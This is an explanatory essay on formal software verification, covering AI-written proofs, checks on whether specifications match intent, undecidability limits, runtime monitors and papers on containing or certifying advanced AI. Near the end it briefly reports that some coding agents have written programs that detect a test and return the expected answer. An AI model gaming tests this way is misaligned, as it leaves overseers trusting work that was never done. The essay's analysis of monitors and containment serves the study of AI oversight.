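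The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), concluding that program verification was impossible in principle and that attempting it was a category error. As Paulson summarises the argument, a proof concerns abstract objects, while a running program is part of a physical machine, which may not do what was proved about the program.

Paulson, who created the Isabelle system used to verify seL4, replies that Fetzer's argument is just the old problem of induction. Nobody can prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models and use them to predict what real objects will do. They cannot prove that nature will continue to match their models, but they can still land a person on the moon. Paulson thinks the argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

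I think this is a good answer to Fetzer but only a partial answer to Smith. We trust Newton's laws because people have tested them so often. Engineers can similarly test a formal model of a processor by running millions of instructions on a real chip and comparing the results. But the designers of the warning station had never seen the moon rise over that radar. A company's formal model of how its suppliers behave would also be based on little experience, and some of the suppliers might be trying to find its mistakes, a problem physicists don't have with Newton's laws.

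Smith agreed that proofs are useful. Writing one forces people to state their assumptions, which often reveals bugs before the proof is finished. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe, for example, how an engineer at Anthropic asked an AI model to formalise some of the company's software, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not yet show whether the code is correct.

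### What AI-written proofs cover in late 2026

In 1985 Smith wrote that proofs were feasible only for programs of up to several hundred lines. AI has now made much larger proofs possible. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding many generated inputs to small test programs, each with an entry point that passes the input to a library.

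Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test entry points cannot crash on any input under 64 MB, meaning that the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such inputs. Testing a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would not have covered all those that are 12 bytes long.

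The proofs assume that formal models of Linux and a RISC-V processor are accurate. They cover only what each test program does with its library, and an application may use the same library differently. They also do not show that the libraries produce correct output. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank square could still pass.

Most people also run different versions of these libraries than the ones the proofs cover. The proofs concern the compiled instructions that a processor executes, and a compiler produces different instructions for a laptop than for a RISC-V chip. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic acknowledges most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard C library.

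Working with compiled programs means nobody has to trust the compiler, and one formal model of the processor is enough for programs written in any language. But the proofs are longer, and common processors are hard to model. Leip compares two versions of a routine that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions, while the x86 version chosen for Leip's project has 316.

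Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, has proved a security property of a complete x86 program running under Linux. They started in mid-September 2026 and released the proof at the end of October. The theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the program runs on a specific processor and that nothing outside interferes with it. It also allows the program to crash during startup, before it reaches its main task.

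*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved a more ambitious kind of property, that compiled code from the messaging app Signal keeps messages secure. For example, someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read that user's earlier messages, and a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the security specifications and a formal model of the processor.

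The proofs cover a small command-line program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one conversations, rather than the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that they leave out the code that generates keys. This gap is important because a faulty key generator can defeat perfect encryption. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how a change to the widely used OpenSSL library in the Debian operating system once made its keys guessable.

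The proofs also rely on assumptions about the underlying encryption methods. Most of the proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, and a separate one covers the secrecy of the initial key exchange against an attacker with a future quantum computer.

DeepMind's team also tested whether their theorems would rule out real bugs. They put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each one violated a security theorem. This is evidence that the specifications are not trivial, but it doesn't show that they rule out every bug.

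### When proofs become cheap

For decades, the most practical objection to verification was its cost. If verifying 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years, few companies could afford verification. But the work on Signal took four weeks. According to the category.xyz blog, a proof about a blockchain's fees took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and AI agents could now probably do more than 95% of that work. Mathematicians have seen the same change. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove a theorem that people had been working to formalise for years.

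These figures do not give a reliable price per line of code, because the projects proved very different things. But the old objection no longer holds for many programs whose developers can state what they want to prove. Cheap proofs can also reduce what people have to trust. Proving properties of compiled code takes more work than proving them of the source code, but that matters less when AI writes the proof and a checker verifies it.

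Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised another objection in 1979. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read, discuss and reuse its proof, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. Proof checkers largely answer this objection, since they remove the need to read the 6.5 million lines about Signal. Someone must still read the other 26,000 lines, the trusted part, which is about three times as long as the seL4 kernel. At 200 lines an hour, that would take 130 hours.

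In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) worries that people will stop examining verified software closely. Researchers spent years examining seL4 and CompCert and building other systems on them, which gave outsiders some reason to believe that the theorems were worth having. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, too much for anyone to examine as closely. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved and what they have assumed.

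A bug in SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, shows why the wording of a verification claim matters. Its developers had announced a project to formally verify all of its core components. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the work established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. A customer who had heard only that SP1 Hypercube was "formally verified" could not have known which parts.

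## How can anyone check that a specification says what was meant?

A customer who knows exactly what a proof establishes about a program must still decide whether that is what they wanted. The logician J. Barkley Rosser raised the same difficulty about a precise definition of logical correctness that was supposed to match his own vague feeling for it. "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" he asked. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), an attack on program verification, opens with his question.

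No proof can answer Rosser's question, because writing the feeling down precisely would only produce a second definition, and he could ask the same question about that one. De Millo and colleagues make a similar point about software. A requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other. De Millo and colleagues thought this was self-evident and were "distressed to learn" that it was controversial.

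It is often easy to show that a specification differs from what was meant. If the finance director objects to a payment that the specification allows, the specification doesn't match what the director wants. But a thousand payments that the director likes don't prove that the director will like the next one, so in practice people check a specification by looking for mismatches.

### Specifications that ask for too little

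*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. Its specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order, but it discards the items it was supposed to sort.

Adding "and contains the same items" repairs the specification, as long as "same" includes how often each item occurs. Given the list 3, 1, 3, the original specification, which requires only ascending order, allows an empty list, a list containing only 7, or the list 1, 3. The repaired one allows only 1, 3, 3. For numbers, the two conditions always leave exactly one right answer. For invoices sorted by due date, they don't settle the order of two bills due on the same day, which matters if there may be only enough money to pay the first.

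A specification can also be vacuous, requiring nothing because its assumptions are never met. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found an example while testing software that translates mathematical reasoning into Lean. They took a valid step that assumed 3ˣ = 5 and made it false by changing a 45 in it to 51. Kimina, a translation model, then declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is already 9. An "if" statement whose condition is never true counts as true whatever it concludes, so the false step became provable. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly allowed *x* to be any real number (the solution is about 1.46).

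The same thing could happen to the company. Suppose it proves that the agent pays an invoice exactly once if the finance director has signed it. If managers sign all the invoices and the finance director signs none, the theorem also holds for an agent that pays every invoice ten times. The company could discover this by looking for one real invoice that the finance director has signed.

A specification can be trivial even when its assumptions are fine. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for example, an interval that includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum. The theorem requires a single point *x* where the function is at least as high as at every point *y*. One plausible-looking Lean version reverses the order and requires only that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as high. This is always true because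 *x* can be *y* itself, so proving it doesn't show that the function reaches a maximum.

### What a verifier's approval covers

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) audited AI-written programs at three levels, checking whether the verifier accepted a program, whether the program's postcondition referred to a separately stated specification, and whether that specification captured the requirement.

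They first reproduced another group's method, in which a model writes programs in Dafny and a tool translates them into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones were tied to a separate specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. For programs without a postcondition, Dafny checked things like whether the program would finish, but not whether it would return the right answer.

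Most of the programs were good, and 92.6% of all the programs the model wrote passed the basic tests, but the proofs gave little reason to expect this. The model was following an example in its prompt that had no postcondition either, so Vempaty and colleagues blame scoring by verifier acceptance rather than the method itself.

Their own system rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to the separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (15%) failed on another. Their example of how this can happen is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a specification called "MaxCorrect", but that specification accepts any output of zero or more, so the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

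Vempaty and colleagues caution that a proof can be meaningful even if it is not tied to a named specification. A good postcondition written directly into the program will fail their check, while a named specification that is always true will pass. The 94.7% of programs with no postcondition are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the 1.9% figure. The failures on hidden tests could also have other causes, such as a fault in the translation from Dafny or in the tests.

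### How faithfully AI models translate

If AI models write the specifications as well as the programs, the operator has to deal with any mistakes they make in translating requirements. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models the source code of real systems and asked them to write formal models in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. For a spinlock, which lets one task at a time use a shared resource, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on every measure. For Etcd Raft, about 2,200 lines of code that keep several computers in agreement, the best result matched only 15% of the code's actions.

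The AI-written formal models violated 8% of the safety properties, which require that something never happens, such as two tasks holding the same lock at once. They violated 42% of the liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, such as a task releasing a lock.

Those models were from 2025, but newer tests have found similar problems. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing TLA+ specifications from descriptions in ordinary language. The strongest model got 16% right, or 26% when the prompt included the interface names, so mismatched names may have caused some of the failures. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which covers repairs to real software, only 56% of AI-written specifications survived an audit that tried to break them. Most often, the failed specifications constrained only part of the required behaviour.

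A model may be able to write a program but not specify it. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 581 problems from programming contests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of them, and two other leading models did so for 57.8% and 51.1%. Of 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly, it could solve 153 in Python.

Feedback from a proof tool helps models write valid specifications, but many of these have the wrong meaning. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked GPT-5.2 to translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Working without tools, it produced 54 translations that Lean accepted as well formed, and two AI judges considered 45 of them faithful. When it could run its drafts through Lean and correct the errors, Lean accepted 203, and the judges considered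 127 of them faithful. The number that Lean accepted but the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76.

*LeanSide* (2026) shows how such repairs can hide a mistake. It describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't fit together. Lean rejected the faulty step, so the system fixed it, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. Cornish and colleagues found the same problem in the specialised translation models they tested. The better these models were at translating correct reasoning, the more often they silently corrected false reasoning. General-purpose models did this much less often.

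The newest models seem far better, at least on textbook mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of their well-formed translations, but newer models reviewed those 54 more closely and found only 4 real translation errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the overall error rate is unknown. The tested models may also have seen the textbooks in training, and a textbook theorem is already much more precise than most software requirements.

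As translators make fewer errors, a larger share of the translations flagged for review are false alarms. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% of the rejections are real errors, and a person who finds eleven false alarms for every real error may stop reading them carefully.

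### Trying examples and altered programs

The most direct check is to run the specification on examples whose right answers people already know. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with four kinds of example for a program that searches a sorted list for a number. The program should return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Example | A good specification should | Mistake it exposes |
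|---|---|---|
| Valid input: the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept it | Requiring each number to be larger than the last |
| Invalid input: the list 3, 2, 3 | Reject it | Forgetting to require a sorted list |
| Right answer: −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Accept it | Allowing only positions in the list |
| Wrong answer: 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Reject it | Allowing any position that holds 20 |

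It is essential to include examples that a specification should reject. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only examples that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 77% of the problems. Its success rate fell to 58% when they also counted examples that should be rejected. Many of the examples to be rejected came from contestants who had written unusual inputs to break one another's programs. A company could similarly ask its auditors to invent payments that the specification should forbid. But testing with examples cannot reveal a mistake in a case that nobody thought to include.

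Another check, often called mutation testing, is to alter the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. The simple payment program's postcondition is that every number in the queue has had exactly one payment order and no number has had more than one. If someone deletes the line that checks whether a number is already in *paid*, the program can pay an invoice twice, and the proof fails as it should.

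If someone adds a line that pays a new, unapproved invoice from outside the queue, the altered program still meets the postcondition, because that invoice has had only one order and no number has had more than one. The proof was valid, but its specification allows unapproved payments. Adding the condition that numbers outside the queue have had no new orders would close this gap. The specification also leaves out the amount and the recipient.

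Some alterations survive for good reasons, such as rewording a log message, so a person has to review those that do. A failed proof can also mislead. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested specifications for C programs against incorrect implementations, and many proofs failed for reasons unrelated to the fault in the code. Only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct. Mutation also misses whatever the program and the specification both leave out. The payment program identifies invoices only by number, so altering it is unlikely to reveal that a supplier might resend a bill under a new number.

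### Comparing two versions

A second specification might reveal that problem if someone else writes it. Suppose the accountant requires one payment per invoice number and the warehouse manager requires one payment per delivery. Paying a bill that was resent under a new number satisfies the accountant's rule but breaks the manager's, so comparing the two rules can reveal the case. If both specifications are formal, a tool can search for cases where they disagree, or sometimes prove that there are none.

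This works only if the authors don't share the same misunderstanding. De Millo and colleagues raised a related objection to verification in general. They argued that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people derived the two independently, and that in practice people revise each in light of the other. The objection is too strong, since a proof can still catch coding errors, but it has some force when one AI model writes both the program and the specification. Using two models may not help much. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The researchers warn that this is not independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

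Asking a model whether a specification matches a requirement is quick, but it misses many errors. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of the 191 faulty specifications it had written. Amster and colleagues suspect that reading "sort a list" first biases a model toward reading the specification as one for sorting. In their tool, one model translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the translation described keeping everything "except the last one", which made the mistake obvious.

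The tool detected 94.5% of defective Dafny specifications. The average of its success rates on good and defective specifications was 93%, compared with 84% for a simple prompt. This advantage nearly disappeared when the strongest judge could also see the specification and the simple prompt included the same guidance. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that someone must also check the translation back into English. They are right that translating back cannot give a guarantee, but it can still be a useful filter, since a mistake gets through only if it doesn't show in the English or the second model misses it.

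### Reading the statement

In the end, a person can read the specification and decide whether it is what they meant. This is easiest when the statement is short, but a short statement may rely on definitions the reader doesn't expect. Zhang and colleagues give an example about square matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The original statement was that any non-empty set of them that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1.

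The Lean version looks the same, but Lean's mathematical library gives matrices that have no inverse an "inverse" of zero, so that the operation always has a result. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness.

Reviewers need to see those definitions. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes pairs of statements that have several reasonable readings, so nobody can judge them without more context. Real specifications can also be far too long to read in one sitting. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill.

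### Would proving the whole system help?

A large system contains many specifications, and any of them could contain a mistake. Proving the whole system correct end to end should leave fewer to trust, because the final theorem does not include the specifications of the system's internal parts.

Suppose one team proves that a payment program is correct if the programming language works as definition *M* describes, and another proves that the compiler implements *M* on a particular processor. Separately, each proof leaves open whether *M* is right. If a proof checker combines them, the resulting theorem is that the compiled program is correct on that processor, and *M* no longer appears in it. The compiler proof would have failed if *M* guaranteed more than the compiler could deliver, and the program proof would have failed if *M* guaranteed less than the program needed.

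The same effect appears in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ in places. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest Lean counterpart uses five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean proof does not show that the paper's argument is correct. This difference does not weaken the Lean theorem, because the checker confirmed that the Lean estimates were strong enough for the rest of its proof. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the estimate and read the final statement and its definitions.

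*The Faithfulness Gap* warns that misstated theorems can spread errors to later proofs that rely on them. This danger is limited in a fully checked proof, because a proved theorem can't make a false conclusion provable. It is true as written, even if it isn't what its author meant. The harm comes when people assume a theorem's name describes it accurately and don't read it, or when they use a statement that nobody has proved.

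The attack on WPA2 worked without revealing the key, but an end-to-end proof might have caught the flaw it used. Proving that the encrypted *messages* stayed secret would have required showing that no phone reused a counter value with the same key. The attempt would have failed if the formal model included lost messages and repeated key installation.

Joining proofs removes the need to trust the specifications in the middle, but people still have to trust the formal model of the hardware at the bottom and the requirements at the top. Those requirements can be long. The railway's would still include all 3,000 pay rates, because the payroll system exists to apply them. An end-to-end proof also does not protect against anything that the top-level requirements leave out, such as a bill resent under a new number.

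## Are there limits in principle to what can be checked?

Suppose the company has a rule that matches its intent exactly: no program may ever pay an account outside the approved list. Its agent now writes small programs to process invoices, and a checker must decide from each program's text whether it may run. No checker can always finish and give the right answer for every program the agent might write. This limit follows from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 about a simpler question, whether a program ever stops.

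### The halting problem

Suppose someone had a procedure *H* that could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could use *H* to write another program, *G*. *G* takes the text of any program and runs *H* to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If it would, *G* loops forever; otherwise, *G* stops.

Now suppose *G* receives its own text as input. If *H* predicts that *G* will stop, *G* loops forever, and if *H* predicts that *G* will loop forever, *G* stops. *H* is wrong either way, so *H* cannot exist.

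To extend this to forbidden payments, take any program *M* and any input *w*. *M* might, for example, search for the solution to a puzzle and stop only if it finds one. Then write this program:

```
run M on w, with no access to the bank
if M stops:
    pay an account that is not on the approved list
```

This program breaks the company's rule exactly when *M* stops on *w*. A checker that was right about every program could therefore tell, for every *M* and *w*, whether *M* stops on *w*. Turing proved that no program can do this. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction, with harm to humans in place of the payment.

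*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. A short program checks the even numbers in order and does something forbidden if it finds an exception, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote, so nobody could certify the program. It passed every test Pérez-Acle ran, up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

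If someone proved Goldbach's conjecture, the checker could approve this program. The halting argument allows such proofs, because it rules out only a single procedure that is right about all programs.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that this limit applies to much more than whether a program stops. If a yes-or-no question about what a program computes has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

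Rice's theorem concerns the output that a program computes from each input. Pérez-Acle proves a version for visible actions such as payments, using a program that runs forever without taking any. If a rule permits this silent program and forbids some program *Q*, we can write a new program that silently runs *M* on *w* and then, if *M* stops, behaves like *Q*. The rule permits the new program if *M* never stops, because it looks just like the silent one, and forbids it if *M* stops, because it looks just like *Q*. Judging the new program correctly would again require knowing whether *M* stops. If the rule forbids the silent program, the same argument works with a permitted *Q*.

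The theorem does not apply to questions about how a program is written. A checker can easily tell whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains any instruction to send money. A program with no such instruction, and no way to get one, will never make a forbidden payment, so checking the text can sometimes settle a question about behaviour.

The theorem also assumes programs that can carry out any computation, without limits on time or memory. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) observes that engineers implicitly exclude the self-referential cases that make halting undecidable.

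### What evidence can confirm

A company might accept a checker that does not always finish. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that may search without a time limit but must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. The table shows when such evidence always exists.

| Rule | For every violation? | For every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: never open the safe | Yes | No |
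| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes is evidence that it does, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and watch. If there were also evidence for every program that never opens the safe, people could solve the halting problem. They would run *M* while searching for evidence that the corresponding puzzle program never opens the safe, and either *M* would stop or they would find the evidence.

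Two reports that differ at some point prove a breach of confidentiality. But suppose the program has published a number after reading one memo and nothing so far after reading the other. It may still publish the same number, and no finite wait can show that it will stay silent forever. Pérez-Acle's definition ignores delays, and a definition that counted them as leaks could give a different result.

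The rule about customers fails for a similar reason. Nobody can confirm by waiting that an answer will never come, and an answer to one customer is no evidence that later customers will get one.

Pérez-Acle proves that compliance with a rule about visible behaviour can be confirmed exactly when a finite record can establish it and a machine can list all the records that would. For example, a record can establish that a program sent the auditors a signed statement before its first payment. Pérez-Acle advises writing rules of this form where possible. This will not help much with a rule like "never pay an unapproved account", because no record of past payments can establish what the program will do next.

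The safe programs that good rules miss need not be huge or exotic. Pérez-Acle shows how to take any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program and write a safe program that the rules miss and that is only slightly longer than they are. The program searches for evidence, under those rules, that it is safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rules certified the program, it would find that evidence and open the safe, so the rules would have certified an unsafe program. Since they never do that, the program searches forever and does nothing else. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was less than 950 characters longer than its checker.

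Someone who trusts the rules can see that the program is safe and add it to the approved list. But another safe program of the same kind will still be missing from the longer list.

### What a time limit changes

If a rule applies only to a program's first *T* steps, a checker can run the program for *T* steps in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within *T* steps, the prediction is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about as long, on some programs, as the program is allowed to run.

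Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the limit, were wrong at every limit.

For the same reason, the finite memory of real computers helps less than one might expect. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without doing anything forbidden, it has repeated a state and will never do anything forbidden. But even with only 100 bits, enough to store about 12 characters of text, running 2¹⁰⁰ steps at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

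These results apply only to checkers that must give the right answer for every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be much faster, and the results do not limit a checker's average speed.

To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none.

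Longer tests did not help as much with confidentiality. At every limit from 64 steps up, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the ones rejected at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that all of them published the same endless sequence for both memos, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

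Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". The evidence supports this for random programs, but the error rates exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle's methods could not determine, which may include some of the hardest cases. AI agents also don't write programs at random. Some coding agents have already written programs that recognise a test and give the answer it expects, so a company should not assume that its agent's programs will be as easy to check as random ones.

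### Access rights and monitors

Security researchers ran into the same limit long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user named O'Hara could ever get access to file X. A year later, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed that no procedure can answer such questions for every system.

"Protection in Operating Systems" describes a system as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists what that user may do with that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might let a file's owner give someone else permission to read it, and others might create new users or files. The question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular permission in a cell that did not have it before.

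Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that such a table can imitate any computer program. The permissions in its cells represent the program's memory, each command carries out one step, and creating new users adds more memory. They arranged the commands so that the permission spreads if and only if the imitated program stops. Predicting whether it will spread would therefore solve the halting problem.

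They also found restrictions that make the question answerable. If each command makes only one change to the table, a procedure can always answer it. The same is true if no command can create new users or objects, because the number of possible tables is then finite. Searching them may still take impractically long. The company can make its own case much easier by letting only two named managers edit the list of approved accounts and letting nobody change who those managers are. There is then no long chain of permissions to trace.

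Another way around the halting problem is to monitor a program as it runs, instead of predicting what it will do, and halt it just before it does something forbidden. A monitor can let the Goldbach program search indefinitely and halt it only if it is about to make the payment.

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, showed in 2000 that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, those whose violations always show up in a finite record. The monitor has to decide whether to halt the program based only on what the current run has done so far. It can enforce "never pay an unapproved account" but not "eventually pay every approved invoice", because an unpaid invoice could always be paid later, and halting the program would guarantee that it isn't. The monitor also cannot enforce confidentiality, which depends on comparing this run with what the program would have done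 if the secret had been different.

A 30-day deadline turns the rule about invoices into a safety property, because an invoice still unpaid on day 31 has violated it. But halting the program at that point does not pay the invoice. Even a safety property can be enforced only if the monitor can detect the forbidden action before it happens and block it, which in practice depends on how engineers build the system.

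### Do these theorems make alignment impossible?

Several papers use such results to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI, but their conclusions depend heavily on their premises. Großmann cites three of these papers to support the claim that alignment is not solvable, but accepts that their results are worst-case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

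Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. They define containment strictly, requiring a control procedure to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A procedure that blocked all the harmful runs and a few harmless ones would not count, though most people would find it useful. They add that in practice people can hope at best for a small but positive error rate. But the errors could all be harmless runs that get blocked, since a checker can refuse any run it cannot classify.

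The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies even if people need to check only one superintelligence, rather than every possible program. They assume that the machine can run any program on any input, and that one of its basic operations harms humans. Given these assumptions, the proof needs only a single machine that runs whatever puzzle it receives and does harm if it finds a solution.

It matters more whether the machine can reach the harmful operation. Even if the invoice agent can run any program, it can't pay an unapproved account if the bank refuses such payments. Alfonseca and colleagues object that machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will need powerful sensors and general programming languages, so the restrictions that verification needs would make them useless. The point about languages is weak, since the verified seL4 kernel is written in C, a general-purpose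 language. The objection to restricting access is much stronger, because a bank can check an account number but no one has a comparable test for harm to humans.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a procedure for certifying AI systems cannot have all of three properties: it never certifies a misaligned system, never rejects an aligned one, and finishes in a practical amount of time. Any two are possible together. Agarwal accepts that today's language models fall outside the undecidability result because their context and numerical precision are limited. For these models, Agarwal relies on the known difficulty of verifying large neural networks, and on the claim that a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so two systems might agree on all of those inputs and differ on others.

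This is a sound argument about testing, but a checker can also read the system. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 whenever its input is above a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 unless they include an input between the two, but a checker that looks up the threshold can. Agarwal's definition gives the checker the whole system, so the conclusion follows only if we also assume that the checker does nothing except try inputs.

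*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers machines that rewrite themselves. If a method of rewriting can turn safe programs into unsafe ones, then under some technical conditions no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only for a system whose behavior no longer changes.

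The conclusion is too strong, because the theorem assumes the machine can rewrite itself in any computable way. Suppose the invoice agent rewrites its rules for claiming discounts every night but cannot change the module that sends payments, which rejects unapproved accounts. The module will keep rejecting those accounts however much the agent's behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita would call this a sacrifice of generality, and it is, since the agent can never improve the payment module by itself.

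Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that safe systems are so rare that training will almost never find one. One theorem assumes that only one behaviour is safe. Two yes-or-no facts about an invoice, for example, give four situations and 16 possible rules for paying or holding it. If only one rule is safe, the safe share is one in 16, and it shrinks extremely fast as the number of facts grows. But if the company forbids payment in only one situation and accepts either choice in the other three, half of the rules are safe.

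Yao also claims that the safe settings of a neural network have "measure zero", which means that a random choice of settings would have zero probability of being safe. As support, Yao reports that 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. That share is small but well above zero. In any case, developers do not choose networks at random.

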